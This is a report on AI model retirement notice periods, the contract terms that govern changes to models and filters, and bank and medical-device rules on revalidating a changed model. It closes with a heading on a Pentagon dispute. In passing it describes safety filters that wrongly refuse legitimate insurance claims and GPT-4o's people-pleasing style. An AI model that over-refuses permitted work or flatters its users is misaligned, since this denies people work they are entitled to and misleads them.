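Anthropic's notice periods rose to about six months for two announcements in the first half of 2025, then fell. Since December 2025, every notice has been within two days of the 60-day minimum. Businesses almost certainly depended on Claude more in 2026 than in 2024, so notice periods should have grown over that time if customer demand lengthened them. Anthropic seems to give only the notice it has promised, whichever model it is retiring.

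The earlier variation in notice periods has other possible causes. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the dates in their names. If it chose those end dates first, the difference between Sonnet 3.7's 114 days' notice and Opus 4.1's 61 may only reflect when it made each announcement. Opus 3 had an unusually devoted following, which might account for its 189 days, but Anthropic had given Claude 2 nearly as much notice in an announcement five months earlier.

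Capacity probably explains the recent pattern better than demand does. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Each model needs chips with its own weights loaded, and a model with few users leaves much of that hardware idle. Anthropic's list contains seven model names from 2025 and, judging by their tentative dates, 15 from the first 11 months of 2026. With new models arriving at more than twice the rate, keeping an old one for another month ties up hardware that more new models need.

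OpenAI has given other reasons for retiring models. In September 2025 it said that use of the older models it was withdrawing was declining. In April 2026 it told customers by email that it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model, according to the forum post *Deprecation notice*.

The mention of declining usage suggests that customers affect how long a model stays available, even if they don't affect how much notice they get. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire the March snapshot of GPT-4 in June 2024 at the earliest. It kept the snapshot 21 months longer than that, though from January 2024 only for existing users. Databricks says it considers a model's popularity and how much it is used in production when setting a retirement date. The insurer's daily requests may therefore do more to keep a model available than a letter to the developer would.

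Customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't clearly fit this pattern. If these models are in as many neglected plug-ins as Digital Matters suggests, their customers should have had a strong claim to the full six months. But requests to the models may have been declining, and neither company says in its announcements how many businesses use a model.

Business demand could still have shaped the policies. OpenAI and AWS both chose six months' notice, which suits a company with a slow approval process, and OpenAI says the time is for evaluating replacements and testing applications. AWS also relieves some of the pressure on Anthropic, since a customer that finds 60 days too short can buy Claude through Bedrock. This doesn't show that customers had to ask for longer notice, since a supplier may offer it because it expects to lose sales otherwise.

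### Access after retirement

A business that misses the deadline may be able to pay to keep using the model. OpenAI says that after a shutdown customers may "in some cases" be able to buy dedicated capacity, which is hardware reserved for them. It publishes no price and directs customers to its sales team. AWS likewise allows for private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Dedicated capacity favours large customers, because a single buyer must pay for hardware that thousands of customers used to share. The insurer, with a few thousand claims a day, would probably find it cheaper to retest.

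In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences the model expresses, without promising to act on them. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point, but keeping the weights gives customers no right to use the models. If a claimant sued over a claim that Sonnet 4.5 had sent to the fraud team, the insurer might want to run the model again to see how it treated similar claims. Once the model had been retired, the insurer would need Anthropic's agreement to do this.

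So far Anthropic has made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to API customers who apply. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant those applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model's character and because the model was interesting to study. Anthropic also cited the model's answers in a retirement interview, and gave the model a newsletter for its essays. Business customers' dependence on Opus 3 wasn't among the reasons, and Anthropic made no promise to do the same for other models.

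### The GPT-4o protest

The clearest case of customers bringing back a withdrawn model involved consumers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users who liked the older model's warm, conversational style protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's manner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured users of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

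OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), which described the campaign as a global coalition of users and developers, accused OpenAI of breaking its promises, including the one about notice, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

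The first protest kept the model in use for about six more months. It may have worked because OpenAI had removed a popular model without warning, whereas by 2026 most users had moved on. The Decoder describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style. If that style is a fault, the protest can be seen as a mild example of what O'Brien and colleagues feared, namely that attached customers would delay a correction.

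OpenAI gave businesses more time with GPT-4o, apparently without a protest. Customers on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept the model in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than consumers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers could keep using the dated snapshots, and when OpenAI announced their retirement in October, it gave 92 days' notice. OpenAI had a practical reason to give businesses longer, since a business that has built a product on a model has more to rewrite than somebody who picks it from a menu.

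API customers lost access to one version, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, much sooner, on 17 February 2026, after about three months' notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that many teams had already started evaluating GPT-5.1 as a replacement.

No business campaign comparable to #keep4o is known at either company. The closest case is the reaction to the retirement of GPT-4.5 preview in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* described anguish and confusion among developers, some of whom had built products around the model's particular characteristics. Part of the confusion came from a June email that OpenAI said was only a scheduled reminder. OpenAI removed the model from the API on 14 July, the date it had announced in April, but kept it in ChatGPT.

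Businesses may also complain privately, to an account manager or during a contract renewal. Microsoft states in its FAQ that customers can't get an exception to extend a model's retirement date, so some have presumably asked for one.

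## Standard contract terms on changes to a model

A private complaint carries more weight when the customer has a contractual right to rely on. Most small customers accept a developer's standard terms, which leave the developer largely free to change its service. Large customers can negotiate, but few of their contracts are public. The main exception is the US government's version of OpenAI's agreement, which shows what a powerful buyer obtained.

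### OpenAI's right to change the service

OpenAI sells its API and its business products under a standard Services Agreement. The May 2025 version lets OpenAI update its services "periodically" and does not mention snapshots or pinning. If an update "materially reduces" what the services can do, OpenAI must email the customer. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it chooses to.

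The current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' online terms. The agreement's exit clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, has the same five-day window and 30-day notice.

Leaving can also be expensive. OpenAI doesn't normally refund fees, and if the customer has promised to spend a minimum amount, the unpaid part is due as soon as the contract ends. The 2025 agreement makes an exception for a customer that terminates "for cause", but doesn't specify whether a loss of functionality counts as cause. If the insurer still owed $40,000 of its commitment, it would have five business days to work out whether giving notice would make that sum due.

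OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects", but it doesn't promise that they will meet the customer's requirements or that it will correct defects.

Customers sometimes also get a service-level agreement, in which the supplier promises a measured standard of performance, such as the share of time the service is running. Neither OpenAI's standard agreement nor its *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, sets a figure for uptime or answer quality. A customer could have such a figure written into its order form, which records what it is buying and at what price.

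A promise of uptime wouldn't help much against a change in a model's behaviour. If 99.9% of requests must get a response, one in 1,000 may fail. A filter that wrongly refuses 2% of requests blocks 20 in 1,000, but the service still keeps its promise because each refusal counts as a response. To cover wrongful refusals, the contract would need an agreed test, such as the insurer's 5,000 old claims, and a limit on how many the service may refuse.

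### Changes to usage policies

A new usage policy can stop a customer's product even if the model behaves as before. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI can change its policies by posting the new version on its website. It gives 30 days' notice if it judges that the change materially affects the customer, though it may give less if the law requires the change. A customer accepts the new policy by continuing to use the service.

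The agreement allows customers who object to stop using the service or terminate under Section 11. But that section allows termination only if the other side becomes insolvent, closes, or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days. An insurer that simply disliked the new policy could stop sending claims, but might still owe its minimum commitment.

Customers with an order form signed by both sides have more protection. Policy changes don't apply to that order unless the law requires them, so the customer normally keeps the old policy until renewal. However, a policy change about a new service or feature applies as soon as the customer uses that service or feature. The agreement doesn't say whether a new model counts as one. If it does, a customer whose pinned snapshot is retired could also lose protection from the new policy, because it would have to move to a newer model.

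These details matter when a developer announces that a policy covers everybody. OpenAI revised its policies to make clear that its tools don't replace professional medical or legal advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from the law firm Baker Donelson to organisations that use AI, said the changes also applied to enterprise and business accounts. Until its next renewal, a customer that had signed an order before the revision could have disputed that the changes applied to it.

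Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that Anthropic also announced new rules about a month before they took effect and called its usage policy a "living document".

### Suspension and special conditions at Anthropic

Anthropic's Commercial Terms, dated June 2025, were still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. They let Anthropic suspend a customer that breaks its rules. A clause that ConductAtlas quotes also allows suspension if a supplier stops serving Anthropic, if the law prohibits serving the customer, or if serving the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. Anthropic accepts no liability for any loss a suspension causes.

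That clause would have made it hard for customers to claim compensation when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. An American firm with no foreign staff might have argued that the government's order, which barred only foreign nationals, didn't prohibit Anthropic from serving it. The firm would then have had to show that Anthropic had no other right to cut it off.

A safeguard can also override a term that a customer has negotiated. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety. This right overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention, and would allow a rule like Fable 5's 30-day retention.

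Customers have even less protection for models that aren't on general sale. Anthropic can change or end a special access programme with whatever notice the programme's terms provide, "if any". For a preview or trial service, it limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the past 12 months, whichever is less.

Anthropic's terms also disclaim responsibility for changes that a cloud company makes to its own platform. A customer that buys Claude through Bedrock gets AWS's longer retirement schedule, but must seek any remedy under its contract with AWS if a change to Bedrock breaks its product.

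### A dispute over a new filter

Suppose the insurer uses a pinned OpenAI snapshot under the standard agreement and sends it 3,000 claims a day. OpenAI adds a filter outside the model, and false refusals rise from 0.2% of claims to 2%, or from six a day to 60. Staff spend ten minutes on each refused claim, so the filter adds nine hours of work a day.

The insurer could prove the rise quickly. It would need about 520 cases from before the change and 520 from after it, according to the formula for comparing two versions, and each set is less than a day's claims. Proving that OpenAI had broken the contract would be much harder.

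The insurer might first rely on OpenAI's promise that the service will match its documentation. It would need to find a statement in the documentation that the filter contradicts. A statement that a snapshot's weights stay fixed wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI hasn't changed the weights. The argument would be weaker with Claude, because Anthropic's documentation says that safety classifiers can change under a pinned model name.

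The insurer could also argue that the filter materially reduced the service and that OpenAI should have sent a notice. The agreement doesn't define "materially". OpenAI would point out that the model still handles 98% of claims. The insurer would reply that refusals had risen tenfold. Its case would be stronger if the refusals were concentrated in one kind of work. If all 60 refused claims concerned ransomware, for example, the model might have become useless to the team that handles cyber insurance.

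If OpenAI had sent no notice, the insurer could not yet use its special right to leave, which begins only when it receives one. It could complain that the missing notice was a breach, but OpenAI would have 30 days to put that right and could probably do so by sending the notice. The insurer would then have five business days to decide whether to leave.

Even with a clear right to leave, the insurer would have only about five weeks between receiving the notice and losing the service, far less than the three months its staff spent on the first model. It would have to move to an untested replacement or process every claim by hand for several weeks.

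The customer also could not safely reword claims to get them past the filter, because the agreement forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations" and OpenAI may suspend those that do.

Damages would probably not cover the loss either. Nine extra hours a day at $40 an hour would cost $90,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI normally limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the insurer paid OpenAI $60,000 a year, it couldn't recover the other $30,000 even if it won. The agreement also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and the two sides might disagree about whether the extra wages were indirect.

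The insurer would have to spend up to 60 days trying to settle the dispute informally and then take it to private arbitration. The agreement bans class actions, so other customers with the same complaint would have to file their own claims. If at least 25 of them used the same lawyers, the arbitration service would group similar claims into batches of up to 50. This would let the insurer share some of the cost, but only if enough other customers filed.

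On its most natural reading, the contract allowed OpenAI to add the filter. The insurer may have a right to leave if an arbitrator considers the loss material, but it would struggle to show a breach unless OpenAI had promised something more specific about refusals.

### The same contract when a safeguard weakens

Suppose OpenAI loosens the filter, and false refusals fall from 2% to 0.2%. The claims desk saves nine hours a day and has no reason to object. But the insurer also uses the same model in a chat assistant for policyholders, who now receive some abusive replies that the old filter would have blocked.

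The standard agreement gives the insurer few grounds to object. The service now does more of what customers ask, so the insurer would struggle to call the change a reduction in functionality. If it isn't one, OpenAI would owe no notice and the insurer would have no special right to leave. The warranty would help only if the documentation described the old filter in enough detail to show that the new one fell short.

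If an update materially diminishes the security features of OpenAI's services as a whole, the customer may also terminate the agreement within five business days. The insurer could try to apply this clause to the filter, but it appears to concern the protection of systems and data. An earlier enterprise agreement between OpenAI and the US government described the security programme as including measures against data loss and unauthorised access.

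Keeping the old usage policy wouldn't help either, because it determines what the insurer may do with the model and doesn't affect what the model may say to policyholders.

Yet the insurer could have to pay for the consequences. The standard agreement makes the customer responsible for checking whether outputs suit its purpose, and requires it to indemnify OpenAI (cover its costs) for third-party claims related to the customer's own application. If a policyholder sued OpenAI over an abusive reply, OpenAI could ask the insurer to pay, although the insurer might argue that the weaker filter was to blame.

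This gives business customers a financial reason to care about safeguards, but only those that affect their own users. Even then, a customer can often manage its own risk for less than it would cost to oppose the developer. The insurer could add its own filter to the chat assistant and keep the lower refusal rate at the claims desk.

OpenAI's copyright protection gives business customers another reason to keep safeguards switched on. The company covers them against certain claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, but its service terms withdraw that cover if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant filters or safety features. If the insurer turned off a filter and then published a copied illustration, it might have to defend itself. But if OpenAI removed the filter, the insurer wouldn't have disabled anything, so this clause gives it no reason to oppose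 the removal.

### What the US government obtained

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, approved an amended version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. It changed several of the clauses that would have caused trouble for the insurer:

| Subject | OpenAI's standard agreement | US government agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Material loss of functionality | OpenAI gives notice and the customer may leave | Needs the government's consent |
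| Withdrawal of a service under contract | No general right to a refund | Refund for the unused part of fees paid |
| Material change to terms or usage policies | Usually 30 days' notice, with an exception for signed orders | Needs a written agreement signed by both sides |
| Suspension for breaking the rules | OpenAI may suspend the customer | Subject to the government's disputes procedure |
| Unpaid minimum commitment when the contract ends | Due at once unless the customer leaves for cause | No such clause |
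| Third-party claims over the customer's application | Customer indemnifies OpenAI | No indemnity, but the customer warrants that no claims will arise |
| Formal disputes | Private arbitration | Federal disputes procedure |

Some of these differences come from procurement law rather than bargaining power. OpenAI's addendum for government customers says that the two sides changed parts of the standard agreement because those parts were inconsistent with procurement law. A private company of the same size couldn't rely on those laws and might get far fewer concessions.

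Individual agencies also didn't have to negotiate these terms themselves, which would have taken months. When GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of approved suppliers, the arrangement came with contract terms already set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA's separate proposals for a federal clause on language models go further than this agreement.

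The insurer's dispute suggests other terms that a customer's lawyers might request. The contract could fix the filters as well as the snapshot, or give the customer three months' notice of any change to the filters. The developer could let the customer test a new filter before switching it on, keep a dated log of changes, and continue the old service until the customer had approved a replacement. The main text of the government agreement and its addendum give the government a veto over material reductions, but they promise none of these things, nor a right to a fixed version.

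In at least one other deal, the government welcomed frequent changes. According to MeriTalk, GSA announced that its agreement with Anthropic would give agencies frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". A buyer that wants each new model as soon as possible has less reason to pay to keep an old one unchanged.

If OpenAI added the same filter to an agency's service and false refusals rose to 2%, the agency could argue that the service had materially shrunk and refuse its consent under the consent clause. OpenAI would then have to show that the loss was immaterial or exempt the agency's requests from the filter. The agency could therefore use its contract to keep the service it had tested, which the insurer could not do.

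The agency might also hold up a necessary correction. OpenAI may suspend the service in a "Security Emergency", but the agreement defines this as dangerous use by that customer or its users. If researchers found that criminals elsewhere could use the model to plan attacks, an agency's use of it only to summarise letters wouldn't meet the definition. Under the agreement, the agency could refuse a filter that seriously disrupted its work, unless the law required OpenAI to act. O'Brien and colleagues warned about this kind of obstacle, though one agency's refusal would do little harm if OpenAI could still add the filter for everyone else.

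The consent clause gives an agency much less power to stop OpenAI from weakening a safeguard, because a model that refuses fewer requests doesn't obviously provide less of a service. Some agencies have another layer of protection under a further addendum, which covers the version of OpenAI's service approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Agencies that use this version's API must check content with OpenAI's moderation tool or an alternative, and must tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse. If an agency uses another company's tool, OpenAI can't weaken that check by changing its own filters.

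### Private contracts and public complaints

It is difficult to tell whether large companies have obtained similar terms. ServiceNow, a business-software company, signed a three-year contract with OpenAI in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the contract's terms, though the Wall Street Journal said that ServiceNow had committed to a certain amount of revenue. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, about 16 months after releasing it, so a three-year contract is likely to outlast several models. ServiceNow may have negotiated how it moves from one model to the next, or it may only have bought access to whatever OpenAI offers.

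OpenAI's standard agreement bars a customer from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party or this Agreement" without OpenAI's written permission. The same restriction applies to OpenAI, and the government version of the agreement keeps it. A publicity clause in an older version of Anthropic's commercial terms also barred both sides from making public statements about the customer's use of the service without permission.

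These clauses may help explain why no business campaign like #keep4o is known. They also make it harder for customers to learn that others object to the same change, or that a competitor has negotiated an exception.

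## Banks and medical-device makers that must revalidate a changed model

The insurer's head of claims tested a model out of prudence, but a bank or medical-device maker may also have to show a regulator that it tested a changed model before relying on it. These firms should therefore have the strongest reason of any customers to want a model left unchanged. They also argue with their regulators in public, so their wishes are easier to learn than those of customers whose contracts restrict public statements.

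### US guidance for banks

For 15 years, large American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Before a bank first used a model, people who had not built it validated it. They examined whether the design made sense, compared the outputs with what later happened, and kept monitoring the model in use. A material change called for a new validation. The same principles applied to models a bank had bought, and the regulators expected the bank to have a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew one.

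The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps all three checks. Banks should still generally validate a model before first use and monitor vendors' models afterwards, although the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendors' models as "streamlined". A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete if it sets suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

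The new guidance is also weaker. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

A footnote to the guidance excludes generative AI (which includes large language models) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies consider these technologies too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave banks to set controls through their general risk management. Banks therefore have detailed federal guidance on validation when they replace a statistical credit score, but not when they replace Claude. A blog post published by FINOS, an open-source software group for the financial industry, argued that the 2011 guidance had never suited systems whose behaviour depends on "a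 vendor's silent weekly model update".

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls by the Trump administration's term, "Super Intelligence". Examiners look mainly at the consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

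According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that changes often or relies on another company's model. It encourages banks to consider whether their vendors must give advance notice of material changes. However, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the language largely permissive. The framework therefore gives banks a reason to ask developers for notice but doesn't entitle them to receive it.

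### British and EU rules for banks

The UK has no such exclusion for generative AI. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has applied its statement SS1/23 to banks that are permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it could cover a language model that sorts complaints into categories. The American definition covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates".

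A British bank should make sure that a vendor's model has passed validation to the bank's own standards, then validate its own use of the model. If it needs to use a model before approval, it should treat this as a temporary exception and tell senior managers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It regulates how they deal with suppliers of digital services, which almost certainly include developers of hosted models. Three articles matter most here:

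- Article 28 keeps the financial firm fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. It requires contracts to let the firm leave in certain circumstances, including after material changes that could affect the service. For critical or important functions, the firm also needs a tested exit plan.
- Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before it signs, whether the supplier would be hard to replace.
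- Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. For critical or important functions, this includes precise performance targets, rights to audit the supplier, and a duty on the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet those targets. It also includes a transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere.

A bank with these terms has far more protection than a customer on OpenAI's standard agreement, who gets five business days to decide whether to leave. But the transition period applies when a contract ends. When a developer retires one model and offers another, the contract continues, so the developer could argue that no transition period applies. A bank could avoid that argument by naming the snapshot in the contract and making the transition period apply when that snapshot is retired. It would also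 need the performance targets to include a maximum rate of false refusals, because otherwise a new filter might not count as a development that the developer has to report.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A medical-device maker normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that often retrains its software could therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make specified future changes without a new application.

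The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might require each new version to detect at least 92% of the strokes in a set of test images, with no more false alarms than the old version. The company could release a new version that met both requirements, but would have to keep the old one if it failed either. A version that also flagged possible tumours would have a new medical purpose, so it would need a new application.

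This arrangement works only if the manufacturer controls when its software changes. Suppose the stroke software sent its findings to a hosted language model, which wrote a summary for the doctor. If the developer added a filter that blocked some descriptions of injuries, the summaries would change even if the manufacturer had pinned the model. The plan couldn't cover that change, because the manufacturer had neither described nor tested it beforehand.

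In August 2024, the FDA said it had not yet authorised any device powered by a large language model, so the makers of authorised devices did not face unannounced changes to a hosted language model. This doesn't show that they had rejected hosted models because of such changes, since language models were still new and made other errors that would worry a hospital.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

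The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include tools that assess people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must first check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the system needs a new check after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes planned and assessed at the start are exempt, much like changes in an FDA plan.

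When a bank buys a credit-assessment tool from a software company, the company is the provider. If the bank then replaces the language model inside the tool and the change is substantial, the bank becomes the provider of the altered tool in the company's place and takes on the provider's duties. The company must still cooperate and supply information. If the bank built the tool itself, it was the provider from the start.

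Responsibility is less clear when the developer of the hosted model makes the change. Under the Act, any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A bank could argue that this applies to a developer that changed the model inside the bank's tool. The developer would reply that it had changed only its own general-purpose service. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The two sides could use that agreement to settle who tests a change and how much notice the developer gives.

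Few firms have had to comply with these rules, because the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The delay also gives most private firms a reason to leave systems unchanged, because a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with an older credit tool might therefore want to keep the same model for as long as possible, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

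### A 12-week validation with 60 days' notice

An invented bank uses a pinned Claude model to read 1,500 customer messages each working day and pick out those that report fraud or financial hardship. Under the bank's own rules, no model may do this work until independent validators approve it. Validating a replacement takes 12 weeks, or 84 days. Anthropic announces the old model's retirement with 60 days' notice, and the bank starts work the next morning:

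| Days after the announcement | The bank's work | The old model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–28 | Staff rewrite the instructions and run old messages through both models | Works |
| 29–56 | Validators examine errors, refusals and unusual cases | Works |
| 57–77 | The new model reads live messages alongside the old one, without acting on them | Stops on day 60 |
| 78–84 | A committee reviews the results and decides | Unavailable |

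The bank is 24 days short. It also loses most of its live comparison, because the old model stops three days after the comparison begins. After that, the validators can compare the new model only with staff decisions.

The bank could have staff read every message until day 84. At four minutes a message, this would take 100 hours a day. At $40 an hour, it would cost the bank $68,000 over about 17 working days.

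The bank could also use the new model provisionally from day 60, as American banks may do with conventional models when the need is urgent. According to Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, the 2026 guidance allows a "minimum viable validation" and conditional approval in such cases. If the new model marked 1,350 of the 1,500 daily messages as routine, checking one in five of these would take 18 hours of staff time a day. But staff would miss most of any hardship reports wrongly marked as routine, because 1,080 messages would go unchecked.

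The bank could also gain time by buying the old model through Amazon's Bedrock, if Amazon still accepted new customers for it. The extra months that Amazon usually allows for Claude models would be more than enough. The bank would have to approve Amazon as a supplier for this work and check that the model gave the same answers there, because Gao and colleagues found differences in Amazon's Llama services.

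The bank could instead start validating a replacement before the announcement, 84 days ahead of Anthropic's tentative retirement date for the old model. It might then pick a model that Anthropic soon stopped recommending, as customers who left Sonnet 4.5 early could have done. That would matter little if the model passed the bank's tests and would remain available long enough.

The safest option is to keep a second model validated and ready. Open Banker recommends this for conventional machine-learning models, which can deteriorate suddenly. A second model from another developer would also help if the first became unavailable without notice, as Fable 5 did. But the bank would have to validate both models and repeat the work whenever either one changed. If the bank used only one model and replaced it every year, validation would still take up 23% of the year.

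How serious the problem is depends on the supplier:

| Change | Notice in days | Compared with an 84-day validation |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement under Bedrock's shorter notice option | 45 | 39 days short |
| Retirement at Anthropic's minimum notice | 60 | 24 days short |
| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 92 | 8 days to spare |
| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5 | 183 | 99 days to spare |

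A developer may add a new filter to a model version that the bank has pinned without giving notice. The bank then can't validate the change before it takes effect. It can only detect the change, limit what the model is used for, and test it while customers wait.

### From a duty to revalidate to resistance

This bank would certainly like another 24 days, but that doesn't mean it would oppose the change itself, let alone defend a safeguard.

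If a stricter filter starts refusing messages in which customers mention suicide alongside their debts, the bank has to review the change, because urgent messages may go unread. It also has to review a looser filter that affects its work. As with the insurer's retesting, both reviews cost about the same, so the cost gives the bank no reason to prefer stronger safeguards.

The same rules also make it hard to keep a faulty model. Under the American guidance, a bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose performance has fallen well below expectations. The AI Act will require providers to correct, disable or withdraw high-risk systems that break its requirements, and device makers already have to deal with unsafe products. Suppose a bank's old model missed one in 10 hardship reports from customers with poor English, and its replacement missed one in 50. The bank could hardly justify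 to its supervisor keeping the old model just because its paperwork was complete. It could reasonably ask for time to test the replacement, and perhaps for a temporary fix in the meantime.

Regulated firms have a better reason to defend safeguards that protect their own customers. The OCC's framework lists false statements about fees, interest rates and account status as possible sources of legal liability, according to the National Law Review. If a developer removed a check that caught such statements, a bank would object or add its own.

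But these rules give companies little reason to notice changes that don't affect their own use of a model. The American guidance for banks defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences", and the FDA considers whether a device is safe and effective for its patients. If a developer removed a filter against bioweapons questions, the bank, like the insurer, would probably have nothing to retest.

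### What banks have asked for

Banks' public requests mostly concern information, time and lighter supervision. In 2024, bankers' associations warned that banks might be unable to oversee all the AI their suppliers use, and asked for guidance that clearly divided responsibilities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). When the agencies revised the model-risk guidance in April 2026, the head of the American Bankers Association thanked them for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

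A month later, four trade groups published a less optimistic account, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026). It drew on a private discussion among banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, and suppliers, including Anthropic, although taking part did not mean endorsing the result. The groups wrote that developers update AI models continuously and that the models are poorly suited to the "static validation" used for more predictable systems. They also wrote that banks depend so heavily on a few cloud companies and AI developers that the banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere".

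The groups asked regulators not to criticise banks for failing to get information that suppliers won't provide, and to let banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests. They also wanted examiners to pay more attention to continuous monitoring and to "circuit breakers", which let a bank isolate a failing system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. They acknowledged that robust real-time monitoring tools were still at an early stage. They did not ask developers to keep old models running or to leave safeguards unchanged.

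However, lighter rules can reduce banks' bargaining power. Banks at the discussion said that when a supplier resists a request, they point to the regulators' detailed guidance on outside suppliers. One participant said that changes such as excluding generative AI from the model-risk guidance could damage a bank's oversight of its suppliers. The groups therefore wanted regulators to keep the supplier guidance detailed but apply it less rigidly to banks. The agencies were already reconsidering that guidance, and the OCC (2026) lists a proposed version dated 11 September.

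Larger banks made a similar argument in a July letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) asked for flexibility and for supervisors to recognise how little control banks have over AI vendors. They also cited a Colorado law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as an example of dividing duties between developers and the firms that use their systems. The law requires developers of certain automated decision tools to tell those firms about material updates. Firms would therefore learn of any material change to a safeguard, whether it was weakened or strengthened.

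These groups were writing to regulators about banks' own duties, so they had reason to stress how little power banks have over suppliers. A bank may well ask a developer privately for a longer notice period. Lawyers do suggest that banks negotiate over changes. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) warns that vendors may modify underlying models without a matching change in the contract, and proposes an AI addendum covering material changes.

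Banks also reduce their exposure by how they design and supervise their systems. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, banks apply stricter explainability controls to credit and customer-facing work than to low-risk office tools. For more autonomous agents, they specify which actions need human approval and which "kill switch" mechanisms must exist. A bank could also run an open-weight model itself so that no developer could replace it remotely, although the groups' letter does not show that banks have abandoned hosted models because of unannounced changes. A bank that can limit a model's work within an hour, and has staff or a second model ready to take over, has less reason to fight the developer over a retirement date.

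## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

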